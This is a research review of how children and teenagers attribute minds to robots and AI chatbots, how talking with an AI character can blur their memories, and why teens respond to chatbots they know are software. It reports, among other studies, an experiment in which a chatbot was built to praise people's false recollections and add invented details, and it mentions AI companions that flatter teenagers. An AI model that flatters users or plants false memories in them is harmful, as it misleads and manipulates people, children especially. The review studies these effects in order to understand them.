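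## What kind of thing children think a talking machine is

A child can know that nobody is typing an AI character's replies and still say that the character thinks, or that it misses her while she is at school. Psychologists call this anthropomorphism, which means attributing human thoughts, feelings or intentions to something that is not human. The term applies whether she believes what she says or is pretending. Researchers were trying to tell belief from pretending well before chatbots could hold a conversation, mostly by asking children about robots.

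### Believing and pretending

Severson and Carlson (2010), in *Behaving as or behaving as if?*, distinguish children who behave "as if" a robot had feelings, knowing that they are pretending, from children who treat it "as" something with feelings because they believe it has them. Both groups may stroke the robot in the same way and say yes when a researcher asks whether it can be sad.

Adults' behaviour toward computers is also hard to interpret. In experiments by Clifford Nass and colleagues, people gave a computer tutor kinder feedback when they answered questions on that same computer than when they filled in a paper form. Yet the same people said that it was wrong to attribute human traits to computers. Nass thought they were applying social habits without thinking. The psychologist Herbert Clark argued that people in such situations knowingly play along, much as they do with characters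 in a theatre. A third possibility is what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance. Someone who says that a chess program "wants" to protect its queen may be using a convenient way to predict its next move, without being mistaken or playing along.

Severson and Carlson give a reason to doubt that children are pretending when they talk about a robot's feelings. Unlike an imaginary companion, a robot dog comes with a personality built in. Children do pretend with ready-made characters such as Batman, but usually by playing the character themselves. Severson and Carlson add that a child who helped to build or control a robot might pretend with it as she does with a doll.

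A girl who really believes that machines can have feelings may take a character's "I missed you" as confirmation. Telling her that the character is an AI would not correct this belief, because she never thought it was a person.

### A third category

Some researchers have suggested that children who say such things have a new category for these machines, rather than being confused or pretending. *The new ontological category hypothesis in human-robot interaction* (2011) proposes that robots with personalities and similar "embodied" computer systems may belong to a new basic category of being, in which case children would think of a robot as neither living nor non-living. The hypothesis concerned machines with bodies, so it may not apply to a character that exists only as text on a screen.

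In a study that Severson and Carlson describe, 7- to 15-year-olds played with a robot dog. Only 21 percent said it was alive, but 74 percent said it could have feelings and 83 percent said it could be their friend. Those answers fit neither an animal nor an ordinary toy. In another study, 5-year-olds said that people have brains and robots do not, while 7- and 11-year-olds said that a robot has a brain, though not quite like a human one.

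Severson and Carlson list five kinds of evidence that the hypothesis needs:

1. Children's answers cut across the usual categories, for example by giving a robot feelings but not life.
2. Children believe what they say and are not pretending.
3. The likeness they see is one of function, not construction, as when they call a robot intelligent in its own way.
4. The answers do not disappear as children grow up.
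5. Children who grow up with more capable robots are more likely than earlier generations to think this way.

The robot dog study provides the first kind. Severson looked for the second in her doctoral research, which *Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now* (Kahn, Kanda and colleagues, 2012) describes. She asked 7- and 10-year-olds about a robot dinosaur called Pleo and several other things, including a stuffed animal. When a child said that Pleo could feel her touch, Severson asked whether she had to pretend that it could. This question showed that children were pretending about the stuffed animal, but those who attributed social and moral qualities to Pleo were not pretending.

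Barker, Severson and Lindner (2018), in *Children's Understanding of Robots*, watched 90 children aged 5, 7 and 9 play with the robot dinosaur Pleo and with a stuffed puppet. The children spent 39 percent of their time with the puppet moving it or otherwise animating it, compared with 7 percent of their time with Pleo. They spent another 23 percent of their time with Pleo trying to get it to respond to them. Barker and colleagues take this as a sign that children were pretending with the puppet and not with the robot. But Pleo moves by itself, so children could pretend with it without moving it, just as two children can pretend to be dinosaurs without moving each other's legs. Severson's direct question is therefore better evidence than the time children spent animating each toy.

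### Preschoolers and pictures of robots

If children have a third category, it might show most clearly at the age when they are first learning to tell living things from machines. In *How do young children deal with hybrids of living and non-living things*, Saylor, Somanader and colleagues (2010) showed fourteen 3-year-olds and twenty-two 4-year-olds pictures of a girl, a video camera and two humanoid robots. They asked whether the thing in each picture had properties of a living thing, such as thinking or having been born, and properties of a machine, such as having wires inside.

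The two age groups differed most over thinking. The 3-year-olds answered yes to 61 percent of the questions about whether the robots could think, compared with 16 percent for the 4-year-olds. Saylor and colleagues also looked at each child's whole pattern of answers. Thirteen of the 22 four-year-olds treated the robots as machines, but only one of the 14 three-year-olds did. Twelve of the 3-year-olds gave mixed answers that fit neither a machine nor a living thing.

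The mixed answers are weak evidence of a third category, because nine of the 3-year-olds gave a mixed pattern for the camera too, and five did so for the girl. Only 64 percent of the 3-year-olds said that the girl was alive. Many were probably unsure what the questions meant, or what cameras and robots are like. By age 4, most children called the robots machines, which is the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts.

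However, children may be more sceptical of a machine in a picture than of one in front of them. In an earlier experiment by the same laboratory, 4- and 5-year-olds watched a real robot approach several balls and hit them, apparently on its own. Children of both ages were willing to say that it could see, think, count and remember. They became less willing when they learned that someone was steering it by remote control. At this age, children's judgments depend on both what a machine does and what they know about how it works.

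### Robovie goes into the closet

Kahn and colleagues introduced 90 older children, 30 each aged 9, 12 and 15, to Robovie, a humanoid robot on wheels. Robovie shook hands, showed each child an aquarium, played a guessing game and asked for a hug, which 94 percent of the children gave. Then a second experimenter interrupted Robovie's turn in the game and said it had to go into the closet. Robovie objected that this was unfair. When the experimenter replied that it was just a robot, Robovie said this hurt its feelings and that it was scared of being alone in the dark.

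The first experimenter then interviewed each child for about 50 minutes. The table gives the share who agreed with each statement.

| Statement | Age 9 | Age 12 | Age 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robovie is intelligent | 93% | 73% | 70% |
| Robovie can be sad | 70% | 73% | 46% |
| Robovie has feelings | 67% | 70% | 43% |
| Robovie can be my friend | 83% | 87% | 60% |
| I could trust Robovie with a secret | 60% | 60% | 50% |
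| It was wrong to put Robovie in the closet | 57% | 70% | 37% |

Children treated the robot Robovie like a person in some ways but not in others. Of the children, 98 percent said it would be wrong to put a person in the closet, and all said a broom could go there. Most agreed with Robovie that it was unfair to cut its turn short, but only 14 percent said nobody could own it.

Kahn and colleagues conclude that over half of the 15-year-olds still saw the robot Robovie as a mental, social and partly moral being. Their figures support this only loosely. Most 15-year-olds called Robovie intelligent and a possible friend, but fewer than half said it had feelings. When the researchers grouped the children by their overall pattern of answers, only 12 of the 30 fifteen-year-olds were in the two groups that scored high on both the mental and the social questions, compared with 22 of the 9-year-olds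 and 23 of the 12-year-olds.

A hidden operator controlled Robovie, though 81 percent of the children rejected the suggestion that a person at a computer was doing so. Robovie could therefore converse with a human's skill, unlike ordinary robots of the time, which makes the study more relevant to today's chatbots than its date suggests. Robovie also made reality claims, telling the children that it had feelings. No comparison group met a Robovie that didn't make this claim, so the study cannot show how many children said that it had feelings because it had told them so.

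Kahn and colleagues think it unlikely that the children were pretending, because they stuck to their answers through a long interview and behaved accordingly. But children can also keep up a game for an hour and act in keeping with it. The interviewer had also been chatting with Robovie in front of the child a few minutes earlier. Someone outside the pretence should have asked the questions, as Taylor and colleagues recommended for imaginary companions.

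### Robots, plants and ghosts

The Robovie interviews also provide the most direct evidence for a third category. When the interviewer asked whether Robovie was a living being, 14 percent of the children said yes, 48 percent said no, and 38 percent would not choose. One child said, "He's like, he's half living, half not." Kahn and colleagues compare the question to asking someone whether an orange object is red or yellow.

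Weisman (2022), in *Extraordinary entities*, doubts that robots are exceptional in being hard to classify as either animate beings or objects. People have always lived with plants, germs and spirits, which are also hard to classify this way. Children do not consistently count plants as living things until about age 7. In Weisman's view, the line between animate beings and objects was never sharp, so children don't need a new category for things that straddle it. A 9-year-old who calls the robot Robovie half living may only mean that the question doesn't suit robots.

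Weisman proposes that when people meet something unfamiliar, they ask what kind of thing it is and what makes it behave as it does. A child can answer the second question without having answered the first. She may explain that Robovie protested because it wanted to finish the game, and also know that it can't catch a cold. She is applying what she knows about minds but not what she knows about bodies, much as people do when they talk about ghosts.

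This explanation fits the robot studies at least as well as a third category does, with fewer assumptions. It doesn't make children's answers any less sincere, since a child who explains a machine's behaviour by its wishes may really believe that it has wishes, whatever category she puts it in. A single study cannot test the hypothesis's prediction about generations, because researchers would have to put the same questions to children who grew up with capable machines and compare their answers with those of earlier children.

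### Telling stories with a red panda

Research with language models has begun to replace the robot studies. In *Young children's anthropomorphism of an AI chatbot* (Kim, Chin and colleagues, 2025), 23 children aged 5 and 6 made up stories with Fluffo, an animated red panda that spoke text written by GPT-4. Only two had used an AI chatbot before. Each child told a story with Fluffo, with a parent, and with both. A researcher checked Fluffo's replies before the child heard them.

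Afterwards, the children answered yes-or-no questions about what Fluffo and their parent could do. The table gives the average number of yes answers out of five.

| Kind of ability | Fluffo | Parent |
|---|---|---|
| Perceiving, such as seeing and hearing | 4.00 | 4.95 |
| Having emotions, such as happiness | 3.57 | 4.86 |
| Imagining, such as pretending and joking | 3.71 | 4.57 |
| Knowing, such as understanding and learning | 4.44 | 4.85 |

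The children rated their parents higher on all four, but they also credited Fluffo with a great deal. Kim and colleagues point out that Fluffo made up stories and asked follow-up questions, which makes a character look knowledgeable. They also note that its animated face seemed to react to the child.

The ratings don't show whether the children believed a machine could see, hear or be happy. The researchers had introduced Fluffo, a red panda, as a fictional character who lived in the nearby mountains. A red panda can see, hear and perhaps be happy, so a child who said yes may have been answering correctly about the character. The interviewer could have distinguished beliefs about the character from beliefs about the machine by asking about the red panda and then about the computer that spoke for it.

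Kim and colleagues also recorded brain activity in 18 of the children, using a cap that measures blood oxygen with near-infrared light. They focused on an area near the front of the brain that helps people work out what others know and intend. Children who credited Fluffo with more perception showed more activity on the right side of this area when they were alone with it (a correlation of 0.68) and less when a parent joined in (−0.66). The researchers suggest that a parent can explain puzzling replies, so the child has less to work out about Fluffo's mind.

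The order of the sessions might also explain the results. As Kim and colleagues acknowledge, the session with both partners always came last, when Fluffo was no longer new. They also measured each session against the average of all three, so a child whose activity was above average with Fluffo alone had to be below average in some other session. The two correlations are therefore partly the same finding. Greater activity in this area also wouldn't distinguish belief from play, because children think about what characters in picture books know and want too.

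Children who were more active during the session alone with Fluffo tended to say at the end that they felt more scared. But hardly any were scared at all, with an average rating of 1.27 on a scale from 1 to 4. Most seem to have enjoyed being with Fluffo, since 15 of the 19 who named a favourite session chose one with Fluffo in it. Children who thought Fluffo had more of a mind did not tend to talk to it more, though the group was too small to rule out a modest link.

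### Knowing and playing along

*Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots* (Jayathilake and Ma, 2026) reviews 35 studies of children and chatbots based on language models. Children in these studies treated chatbots as friends, teachers or parental figures and asked them about their age or favourite things, and many thanked them. In ten of the studies, the chatbot had a non-human or cartoon form, such as a tree, an emu or a lagoon. Jayathilake and Ma conclude that fluent conversation is enough to make children anthropomorphise a machine, whatever it looks like. But several of these characters also had cartoon faces or voices, so the studies don't isolate the effect of conversation.

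The finding most relevant to reality claims is what Jayathilake and Ma call "dual consciousness". A child may correctly say that humans programmed the chatbot and then ask it for its favourite colour. Some children also predicted that it would start an answer with a disclaimer such as "As an AI language model". Jayathilake and Ma conclude that children suspend disbelief, willingly going along with the illusion while remembering what the chatbot is, and are not confused about reality.

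This reassuring conclusion agrees with what is known about pretend play and imaginary companions, but it rests on only eight of the 35 studies, and not all of the examples support it. A child who asks a chatbot for its favourite colour may be playing, making polite conversation or testing what it will say. She may also think that a chatbot can have a favourite colour, even if she knows that people made it.

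In two of the eight studies, children described a chatbot or AI assistant as made by humans but able to think for itself. They were stating a belief about the machine rather than suspending disbelief. The theme therefore combines children who are pretending (behaving "as if", in Severson and Carlson's terms) with children who believe what they say (behaving "as"). Children who are pretending only need the character to stop playing when asked, but the others may have a mistaken idea about machines that stopping the game would not correct.

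Jayathilake and Ma's comparison of ages also can't show whether the youngest children recognise disclaimers. They report that this ability appears in middle childhood and adolescence but not in the youngest children, and infer that the youngest lack its protection. But the finding comes from two studies, one of children aged 9 to 14 and the other of children aged 7 to 13, so neither could have found the ability in a 5-year-old. Only about a fifth of the studies in the review included the youngest group. Young children may well fail to understand a disclaimer, and those who can't yet read will miss a written one, but these two studies did not test that.

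Most of the studies lasted one session or a few short ones, so they show how children respond to a chatbot that is new to them, not what they think of a character after talking to it every night for six months.

### How the answers change with age

The studies suggest that children first stop thinking of machines as alive, later stop attributing feelings to them, and stop attributing thought to them last, if at all. In one study that Saylor and colleagues discuss, children answered questions about whether a humanoid robot was alive, had a heart or brain, or knew and wanted things. Three-year-olds said yes to 95 percent of the questions, 4-year-olds to 68 percent and 5-year-olds to 42 percent. For a person, the right answer to every question would have been yes, so some of the youngest children may simply have said yes to everything. But Weisman's survey of the research supports the general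 trend, reporting that only very young children seem at all confused about whether robots are alive, while people of every age readily describe robots as having goals and memories. Findings about feelings and friendship are more mixed.

Children do not become steadily less likely to attribute feelings to machines as they get older. In the robot dog study, answers did not vary significantly between ages 7 and 15, and 9- and 12-year-olds judged Robovie about equally emotional. Few of the younger children whom Langer and colleagues tested thought SmartBot had feelings, but SmartBot only produced stories and pictures on request, whereas Robovie complained about its treatment. What a machine does and says may therefore affect a child's answer as much as the child's age does.

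Experience also matters. Severson and Carlson describe a study in which children who knew more about robots were less likely to call one alive but more likely to call it intelligent, though not in the way people or animals are. Familiarity went with a more accurate view of whether the robot was alive, but not with general scepticism about it.

The evidence is thinnest for early childhood. Çeri and Yılmaz (2026), in *Artificial intelligence interaction is not equivalent to social interaction*, reviewed research on AI and children up to age 5, but had to rely on studies of older groups for much of their evidence, including primary school pupils and preteens at an outdoor camp. They acknowledge that they are extrapolating when they warn that AI may give young children an illusion of social interaction.

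Talking toys make this gap more important, because they bring language models to children who can't yet read or type. The closest thing to a toy in the studies that Jayathilake and Ma reviewed was "Mr Tree", a talking tree for children aged 3 to 5. In that study and one with 8- to 12-year-olds, children explained a chatbot's silence by saying that it was hungry, tired, scared or dead. We would expect these answers from a child who thinks the chatbot is alive, but a child might also give them as part of a game. "Dead" could also be a figure of speech, as it is when adults use it for a phone with no battery left. To tell these apart, a researcher could again use Severson's question and ask whether the tree really gets hungry or whether the child has to pretend that it does.

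Teenagers separate thinking from feeling more clearly. Bangor University's *New report shines a light on how teenagers are using AI companions* (2026) describes a study of 13- to 18-year-olds in which 56 percent believed that AI companions can think or understand, but 77 percent rejected the idea that AI companions can feel. The 56 percent are not necessarily mistaken, since a teenager who says that a chatbot understands her may mean only that it gives sensible replies. But a teenager who believes that AI companions can think but not feel has a reason to doubt a character that says "I missed you" and much less reason to doubt one that says "I understand you better than your friends do".

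## Remembering what was real, imagined or said by a machine

Most of these studies asked children about a machine while it was in front of them or soon afterwards. But a child who treats a chat with an AI character as a story at the time may remember it differently a month later. She may recall that jellyfish have no brain, or that someone promised her a puppy, but forget whether she heard it from her teacher, her mother or the AI character.

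Source monitoring, the ability to work out where a memory came from, is different from the ability to tell fantasy from reality. A 7-year-old may know that talking seals don't exist and still misremember who told her that seals can sleep underwater.

### How people infer where a memory came from

*Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993), the standard account, proposes that memories carry no label showing their origin, so people infer it from what a memory is like. For example, someone who remembers the sound of a news story but no pictures may conclude that she heard it on the radio (*Monitoring what is real*).

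Memories of real events usually contain more sights, sounds and surroundings than memories of imagined ones. Imagined events leave more traces of mental effort, such as deciding what should happen next. People also consider whether a memory is plausible, so an adult who vividly remembers flying over her school concludes that she dreamt it. Earhart and Roberts (2014), in *The role of executive function in children's source monitoring*, explain that people often make these judgments quickly and without noticing, for instance by recalling a remark in a particular person's voice. People can also reason more carefully by checking a memory against other memories, but young children may be unable to coordinate the steps this takes.

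A child may remember the effort of making up what an imaginary companion said, which should help her recognize that she imagined it. This cue should help much less with an AI character, because its words came from outside her head and her memory of them will resemble her memory of a conversation with a person.

A child may remember where she heard something and still not know whether to believe it. Gander, Szita and colleagues (2023), in *Memory of Fictional Information*, argue that source monitoring alone cannot keep fact and fiction apart. In one of their examples, someone who took part in a fantasy role-play has to remember that the king's murder was fictional but that she really hid in a forest. An AI character mixes fact and fiction in a similar way if it explains fractions and then describes its childhood.

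Gander and colleagues also point out that many clues to fiction are present only when people first encounter it. People can tell how to take a story from being in a theatre or seeing the cover of a book of fairy tales, but these clues are usually absent when they remember the story later. The same would be true of a notice above a chat window saying that the character is invented. Adults also make such mistakes. In one study the paper describes, people knew they were reading a fictional story but later came to believe its false statement that the Atlantic is the largest ocean.

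### Done, imagined or heard in a story

How well children remember where a memory came from depends on which sources they have to tell apart. Foley and Johnson (1985), in *Confusions between memories for performed and imagined actions*, compared 6- and 9-year-olds with adults. The children were as good as the adults at distinguishing what they had done from what they had seen someone else do, but they had particular trouble distinguishing what they had done from what they had only imagined doing. This trouble held for a range of actions.

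Later work supports the finding about other people's actions. In *The self‐memory system*, 378 children aged 3 to 11 recalled an average of 2.71 of their own actions and correctly attributed 2.59 to themselves. They recalled 2.00 of the researcher's actions and correctly attributed 1.83 to the researcher. So when children remembered an action, they nearly always knew who had done it. Their scores rose steeply with age, perhaps mostly because older children remembered more actions.

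Earhart and Roberts tested a distinction closer to the one children must make with AI characters. They showed 263 children aged 4 to 8 a live science demonstration about the human body and told them a similar story with words and photographs on a laptop. The staff repeatedly called one "the real-life demonstration" and the other "the story". Four to seven days later, a new interviewer asked which details had come from which. The 7- and 8-year-olds were more accurate than the younger children. Those aged 4 to 6 did better when they considered both sources together than one after the other. According to Earhart and Roberts, children match adults on many such tasks only from about age 10.

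It is less clear which kind of mistake children make more often. In earlier experiments, they tended to say they had seen something when they had only been told about it. But in *The effect of disagreement on children's source memory performance*, children of both ages tested were better at identifying what they had been told than what they had seen. The researchers suggest that hearing someone speak may have been more distinct than glancing into a container. If so, a memorable conversation with an AI character might be fairly easy to identify later.

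### Repeated questions about events that never happened

The experiments described so far tested whether children confuse two things that both happened. Ceci, Loftus and colleagues (1994) instead tested whether preschoolers would come to remember events that had never happened to them. *The nature of children's true and false narratives* (Bruck, Ceci and Hembrooke, 2002) describes the method. Parents listed four events that their child had experienced and confirmed that four others had never happened. The false events included a hot-air balloon ride and a bicycle fall that needed stitches.

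Once a week for 11 weeks, an interviewer told the children that their mothers had said all eight events happened. The children had to picture each event and think about what they were wearing, who was with them and how they felt. Over the weeks, they agreed more and more often that they remembered the false events, especially the pleasant one. Many still insisted the events were real after being told they had not happened. Ceci and colleagues concluded that children of all ages can make such errors but that the youngest preschoolers may be especially vulnerable.

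An AI character can easily repeat a story, invite a child to imagine it, and praise her for agreeing. Bruck and colleagues identify such praise as another risk. In an experiment they describe, an interviewer asked children misleading questions about a visitor to their class. When the interviewer praised children for going along and criticised them for resisting, they agreed with more than 40 percent of the false suggestions, while children who got no feedback agreed with 14 percent.

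Repeated suggestion can also make detail an unreliable sign that a child's account is true. When Bruck and colleagues used several suggestive techniques on preschoolers, the children gave more spontaneous details about false events than about true ones, although their false accounts were less consistent from one telling to the next. In other studies, judges, lawyers and mental health workers could not reliably tell children's true and false accounts apart. Parents would probably do no better with a child's detailed story about a day out with an AI character.

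These results may not apply directly to everyday chats. Bruck and colleagues stress that children are quite accurate when neutral interviewers question them, even after a long delay and with an occasional leading question. In one experiment, after two suggestive interviews, many young children accepted that they had once been lost, but they rarely accepted that they had been given an enema. The 11-week study also relied on the word of the child's mother, whom a child has good reason to trust.

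Some of the children may only have been agreeing with an adult. They insisted on their answers after being corrected, which counts against this, but a child may also stick to an answer to avoid admitting that it was wrong. The tendency to agree does not simply fall with age. Preschoolers are more likely than adults to go along with a false statement, but *Lie for Me* cites a study in which older children were less likely than adults to do so.

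Suggestion can also distort memories of something seen on a screen. In *Children's suggestibility for neutral arbitrary actions*, Vaporova and Zmyj (2023) showed 32 children aged 5 and 6 an adult on television performing eight simple actions. Suggestive questions made false memories more likely, and learning the rules for four of the actions beforehand did not help.

### The Tooth Fairy and a swim with whales

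Children's beliefs can also shape what they say they remember. In *The tooth, the whole tooth and nothing but the tooth*, Principe and Smith (2008) asked 5- and 6-year-olds who differed in how firmly they believed in the Tooth Fairy to describe the last time they had lost a tooth, either truthfully or in a fun way. Gizmodo's *Believing in the Tooth Fairy Can Warp Your Young Mind* quotes the main result, which was that many full believers reported supernatural experiences that fitted the myth under both instructions, while children who knew she was made up recalled mainly realistic events.

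If the believers had only been telling a good story, they should have stopped when asked for the truth. But a supernatural report is not necessarily a false memory. A child who hears her father creeping about at night and thinks he is the Tooth Fairy has misinterpreted a real noise, and she may remember it accurately. The same could happen with an AI character. A girl who believes that Gwen Stacy lives nearby might mistake a stranger at the bus stop for her and later say truthfully that she remembers seeing Gwen.

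Segovia and Bailenson (2009) tested whether virtual reality could give children memories of things they had never done, such as swimming with whales. They assigned 55 preschool and primary school children to see a virtual version of themselves performing the action, see another virtual child perform it, imagine it, or do none of these. The researchers questioned the children beforehand, immediately afterwards and about five days later.

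Primary school children formed more false memories after watching a virtual version of themselves in the event or imagining it than after doing neither. Among preschoolers, the condition made no difference. Each condition included only about seven children from each age group, and the effect of the virtual self after five days was borderline under a stricter test. The imagination result is more relevant here because an AI character can ask a child to picture herself on a beach, which requires no headset.

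### What chatbots do to adults' memories

Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, tested whether a chatbot can distort memory. They showed 200 people a silent video of a shop robbery. Some then answered 25 questions, five of which contained false information. One implied that the robbers came by car, when they had walked. Each of these participants got the questions from an online form, a chatbot with a fixed script or a chatbot that used a language model. The researchers instructed the language model to agree with participants' answers and reinforce them. The control group went straight to the memory test. The table gives the average share of the five false details that people remembered as true.

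| Condition | Immediately | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| No misleading questions | 11% | 20% |
| Online form | 22% | 29% |
| Scripted chatbot | 27% | 28% |
| Language model | 36% | 37% |

The participants knew they were talking to an AI police chatbot but still made the errors. Chan and colleagues emphasise that the false memories lasted a week, but by then the control group was making more errors than before, so the difference between the groups had narrowed from more than threefold to less than twofold. The chatbot was also unusually harmful by design. When someone wrongly confirmed that there was a camera where the robbers had left their car, it praised their attention to detail and added that the camera had probably filmed the car. Still, an AI character meant to keep a story going might respond similarly. *Unavoidable Social Contagion of False Memory From Robots to Humans* found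 a similar effect with a robot.

The two experiments involved 120 people. Chan and colleagues report that 77 percent of the wrong words the robot supplied ended up in participants' memories.

In a 2025 experiment that MIT Media Lab summarises, 180 people read an article and then either discussed it with a chatbot, read a summary of it or did neither. A chatbot that inserted false information produced more false memories than a misleading summary did. However, the researchers tested only immediate recall, according to PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation*. In another 2025 experiment, with 200 people, AI-generated videos based on altered photographs roughly doubled the number of false recollections.

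Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) studied source monitoring in *The AI Memory Gap*. They had 184 people think up solutions to problems and write a sentence about each one, with or without a chatbot. A week later, people had the most trouble remembering the source when they and the chatbot had each done part of the work. If the chatbot had supplied the idea and the person had written the sentence, the odds of correctly remembering where the idea came from were 95 percent lower than if the person had done both. Participants also overestimated their accuracy. A child who makes up a story with an AI character is similarly combining their own contributions with the AI's.

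None of these experiments tested children, and no published experiment appears to have measured whether a chatbot can give a child a false memory. It probably can, since a chatbot can use the same techniques that mislead children when adults use them. The figures from adult participants don't show how often this would happen in children. They may be too low for preschoolers, who are more suggestible than adults, unless preschoolers trust a chatbot less than they trust an adult.

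It is uncertain whether older children make more or fewer memory errors than adults. In *Short-Term Phantom Recollection in 8–10-Year-Olds and Young Adults*, children had fewer false memories than adults after studying lists of related words. People who study "weep", "sorrow" and "tears", for example, often wrongly remember seeing "cry". But these errors come from a person's own associations, so making fewer of them doesn't show that a child would resist a chatbot's suggestions.

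The adult experiments also tested memories of a video or an article, not of the participant's own life. Chan and colleagues cite a combined analysis of eight studies in which researchers suggested to 423 people that invented events had happened in their past. About 30 percent formed a false memory. The share rose to 46 percent when the suggestion included personal details, the participants had to imagine the event and there was no photograph of it. An AI character that has details of a user's life could meet all three conditions. People already use AI characters to revisit a shared past. *Remember You* (2026) examines "deadbots", which imitate someone who has died, and warns that conversational AI may create false memories.

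### The day at the sea

Suppose Nora, who is 8, chats most evenings with Lily, an AI character presented as a girl her age. Over several sessions, Lily describes "the day we went to the sea", when a dog stole their sandwiches, and says they will all go back in the summer. Nora's family did spend a day at the coast last year. A month after the last chat, her grandmother asks her about the day at the sea. The table applies the framework to what Nora might remember.

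| Cue | How it could help | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Sensory detail | She remembers words on a screen, not wet sand or the smell of salt | She pictured the beach every evening, or Lily sent her an image of it |
| Mental effort | She remembers choosing the dog's name | Lily invented the rest, so Nora has no memory of making it up |
| Plausibility | A character on a tablet cannot go to the beach | Her family did go, and dogs do steal sandwiches |
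| Setting | She remembers sitting in bed with the tablet | After many sessions, she remembers the story but not where she heard it |
| Other people | Her mother says there was no dog | Lily keeps saying how much Nora laughed at it |

Nora probably won't conclude that Lily came to the beach, because she knows Lily from the tablet and has no memory of travelling with her or seeing her there. She could more easily add the dog to her memories of the family's trip, because a dog fits what happens at the seaside. Similarly, Dolan (2026) reports in *Psychologists implant false beliefs to understand how human memory fails* that adults formed more false beliefs about highly plausible events, but only when they thought the events had happened just once, as a particular day at the sea would.

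*Are Children's False Memories More Persistent than their True Memories?* reports three experiments with 5- and 8-year-olds. The results fit the theory that true memories depend at first on exact details, which fade, while false memories depend on the general meaning, which lasts. The month's delay may therefore not help Nora, because she may forget what Lily actually wrote but remember the idea of a dog on the beach.

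Nora could also misremember who promised to go back in the summer. Her parents might well have said it, so the promise's plausibility doesn't help her work out who made it. If Lily speaks aloud, Nora may remember the promise in Lily's voice and know it was hers. Otherwise, she may expect a holiday that her parents never offered.

If the model couldn't access earlier chats, it would probably change the dog's colour or leave the dog out, and Nora might notice that the story kept changing. Saved memories would make the story more consistent, so limits on what a chatbot may store about a child could also affect what the child later believes.

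Nora's grandmother can help by asking what happened at the sea before mentioning a dog, since young children tend to say yes to yes-or-no questions. If Nora brings up the dog herself, her grandmother could ask whether it was on the family's trip or in Lily's story. Earhart and Roberts found that considering both sources together made no difference for 7- and 8-year-olds, but the question might help Nora's 5-year-old brother if he had been listening.

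## Adolescents who know it is software and respond as if to a person

By the time Nora is 15, she will probably be able to explain easily that Lily was a computer program. Dave Anderson, a psychologist interviewed for Child Mind Institute's *AI Chatbots and Teens*, says most teenagers understand that an obliging chatbot doesn't offer a real relationship and that it flatters them, or "glazes" them, as they put it. Most teenagers in the Bangor University study also rejected the idea that AI companions can feel.

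Yet a teenager who can say all this may still fall in love with an AI character or feel guilty about neglecting it. This doesn't necessarily mean she is confused about what it is, because adults who certainly know respond to machines in similar ways. *A fictional dualism model of social robots* (Sweeney, 2021) describes a workshop in which the researcher Kate Darling gave groups of adults Pleos, the robot dinosaurs that Severson used with children. After the groups had played with the robots, Darling asked them to tie up, strike and destroy them, and many refused. One woman took out her Pleo's battery and later admitted, sheepishly, that she had wanted to spare it the pain.

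Conversation can have a similar effect. In *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions* (2026), Ho, Hu and colleagues had 52 university students in Singapore chat with ChatGPT as a friend for at least five minutes an evening for five days, and write a journal for another five. The students rated AI's empathy at 68 out of 100 after the chats and 52 after the journal. They also rated it slightly more alive after the chats (3.28 versus 3.00 on a 5-point scale), while the difference in how humanlike they found it (3.20 versus 2.98) was not statistically significant. Ho and colleagues suggest that users may regard chatbots as a separate kind of living thing. The evidence for this is weak, because the two differences are nearly the same size, and one was barely significant while the other narrowly missed. The difference in empathy is more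 convincing, and it may have taken as little as 25 minutes of conversation.

### Anna Karenina and the glass walkway

Philosophers have long puzzled over a similar gap in people's responses to fiction. In 1975, Colin Radford asked how readers can be moved by the fate of Anna Karenina. Three statements all seem true, but they can't be true together:

1. People grieve for someone only if they believe she exists.
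2. Readers know that Anna Karenina does not exist.
3. Readers grieve for her.

Radford concluded that the readers' feelings are irrational. Kendall Walton rejected the third statement. In his view, readers grieve within a game of make-believe, and what they feel is a "quasi-emotion" that depends on the game. *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (Voinea, Register and colleagues, 2026) applies this debate to chatbots and mentions another answer, that such feelings are really about people in the same position as the character. A girl who pities a lonely AI character may be thinking of lonely people she knows, or of herself.

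None of these answers requires readers to believe Anna is real, and a teenager can likewise cry over an AI character without believing it is real. But readers can't do anything for Anna, whereas a teenager using a chatbot can stay another hour because the character asks her to, so her actions need explaining as well as her feelings.

Gendler (2007), in *Alief and Belief*, explains how people can act against what they believe. Visitors to the Grand Canyon Skywalk, a glass walkway 4,000 feet above the canyon floor, believe it will hold them, or they wouldn't step onto it. Some are terrified anyway. Gendler calls their state an alief, meaning an impression of something, a feeling and a readiness to act that arise together whatever the person believes. On the Skywalk, these are the sight of a long drop, fear and an urge to retreat.

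A message on a phone could work the same way. When an AI character writes "I missed you", a 15-year-old feels warmth towards it and starts to reply. She has learned this response over thousands of exchanges with people, and knowing that software wrote the words doesn't undo it.

Reminding her may not help much either. Gendler describes an experiment by the psychologist Paul Rozin and colleagues in which people watched an experimenter pour sugar into two bottles, then chose which to label "sucrose, table sugar" and which to label "not sodium cyanide, not poison". They were still reluctant to drink Kool-Aid sweetened from the second bottle, because the word "poison" put them off despite the "not". A character that says "I'm not really your girlfriend, but I love you" might likewise stir the feelings it disclaims.

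According to Gendler, an alief, or automatic response, weakens only slowly, as a person gets used to the situation. She imagines having to cross a glass bridge to rescue her child. She would cross because she believes the bridge is safe, but she would still shudder. Similarly, a teenager who stays in a chat only because of an automatic response should be able to leave when something important comes up, though with a pang.

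Automatic responses explain such moments better than they explain months of devotion, because a boy who turns down invitations every weekend so he can talk to a character has had plenty of time to think about what he is doing. Albahari (2014) accepts that aliefs exist but thinks they explain less than Gendler claims. Schwitzgebel (2008), in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, considers someone who sincerely says that the races are intellectually equal but doesn't behave accordingly. In his view, it is not quite right to say either that she believes it or that she doesn't. By the same reasoning, the boy may tell anyone who asks that nobody is waiting for him in the app and still not fully believe it. Schwitzgebel adds that important beliefs often change only gradually and with effort. If so, the boy may need time before he fully believes what he already says.

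### Playing with a character

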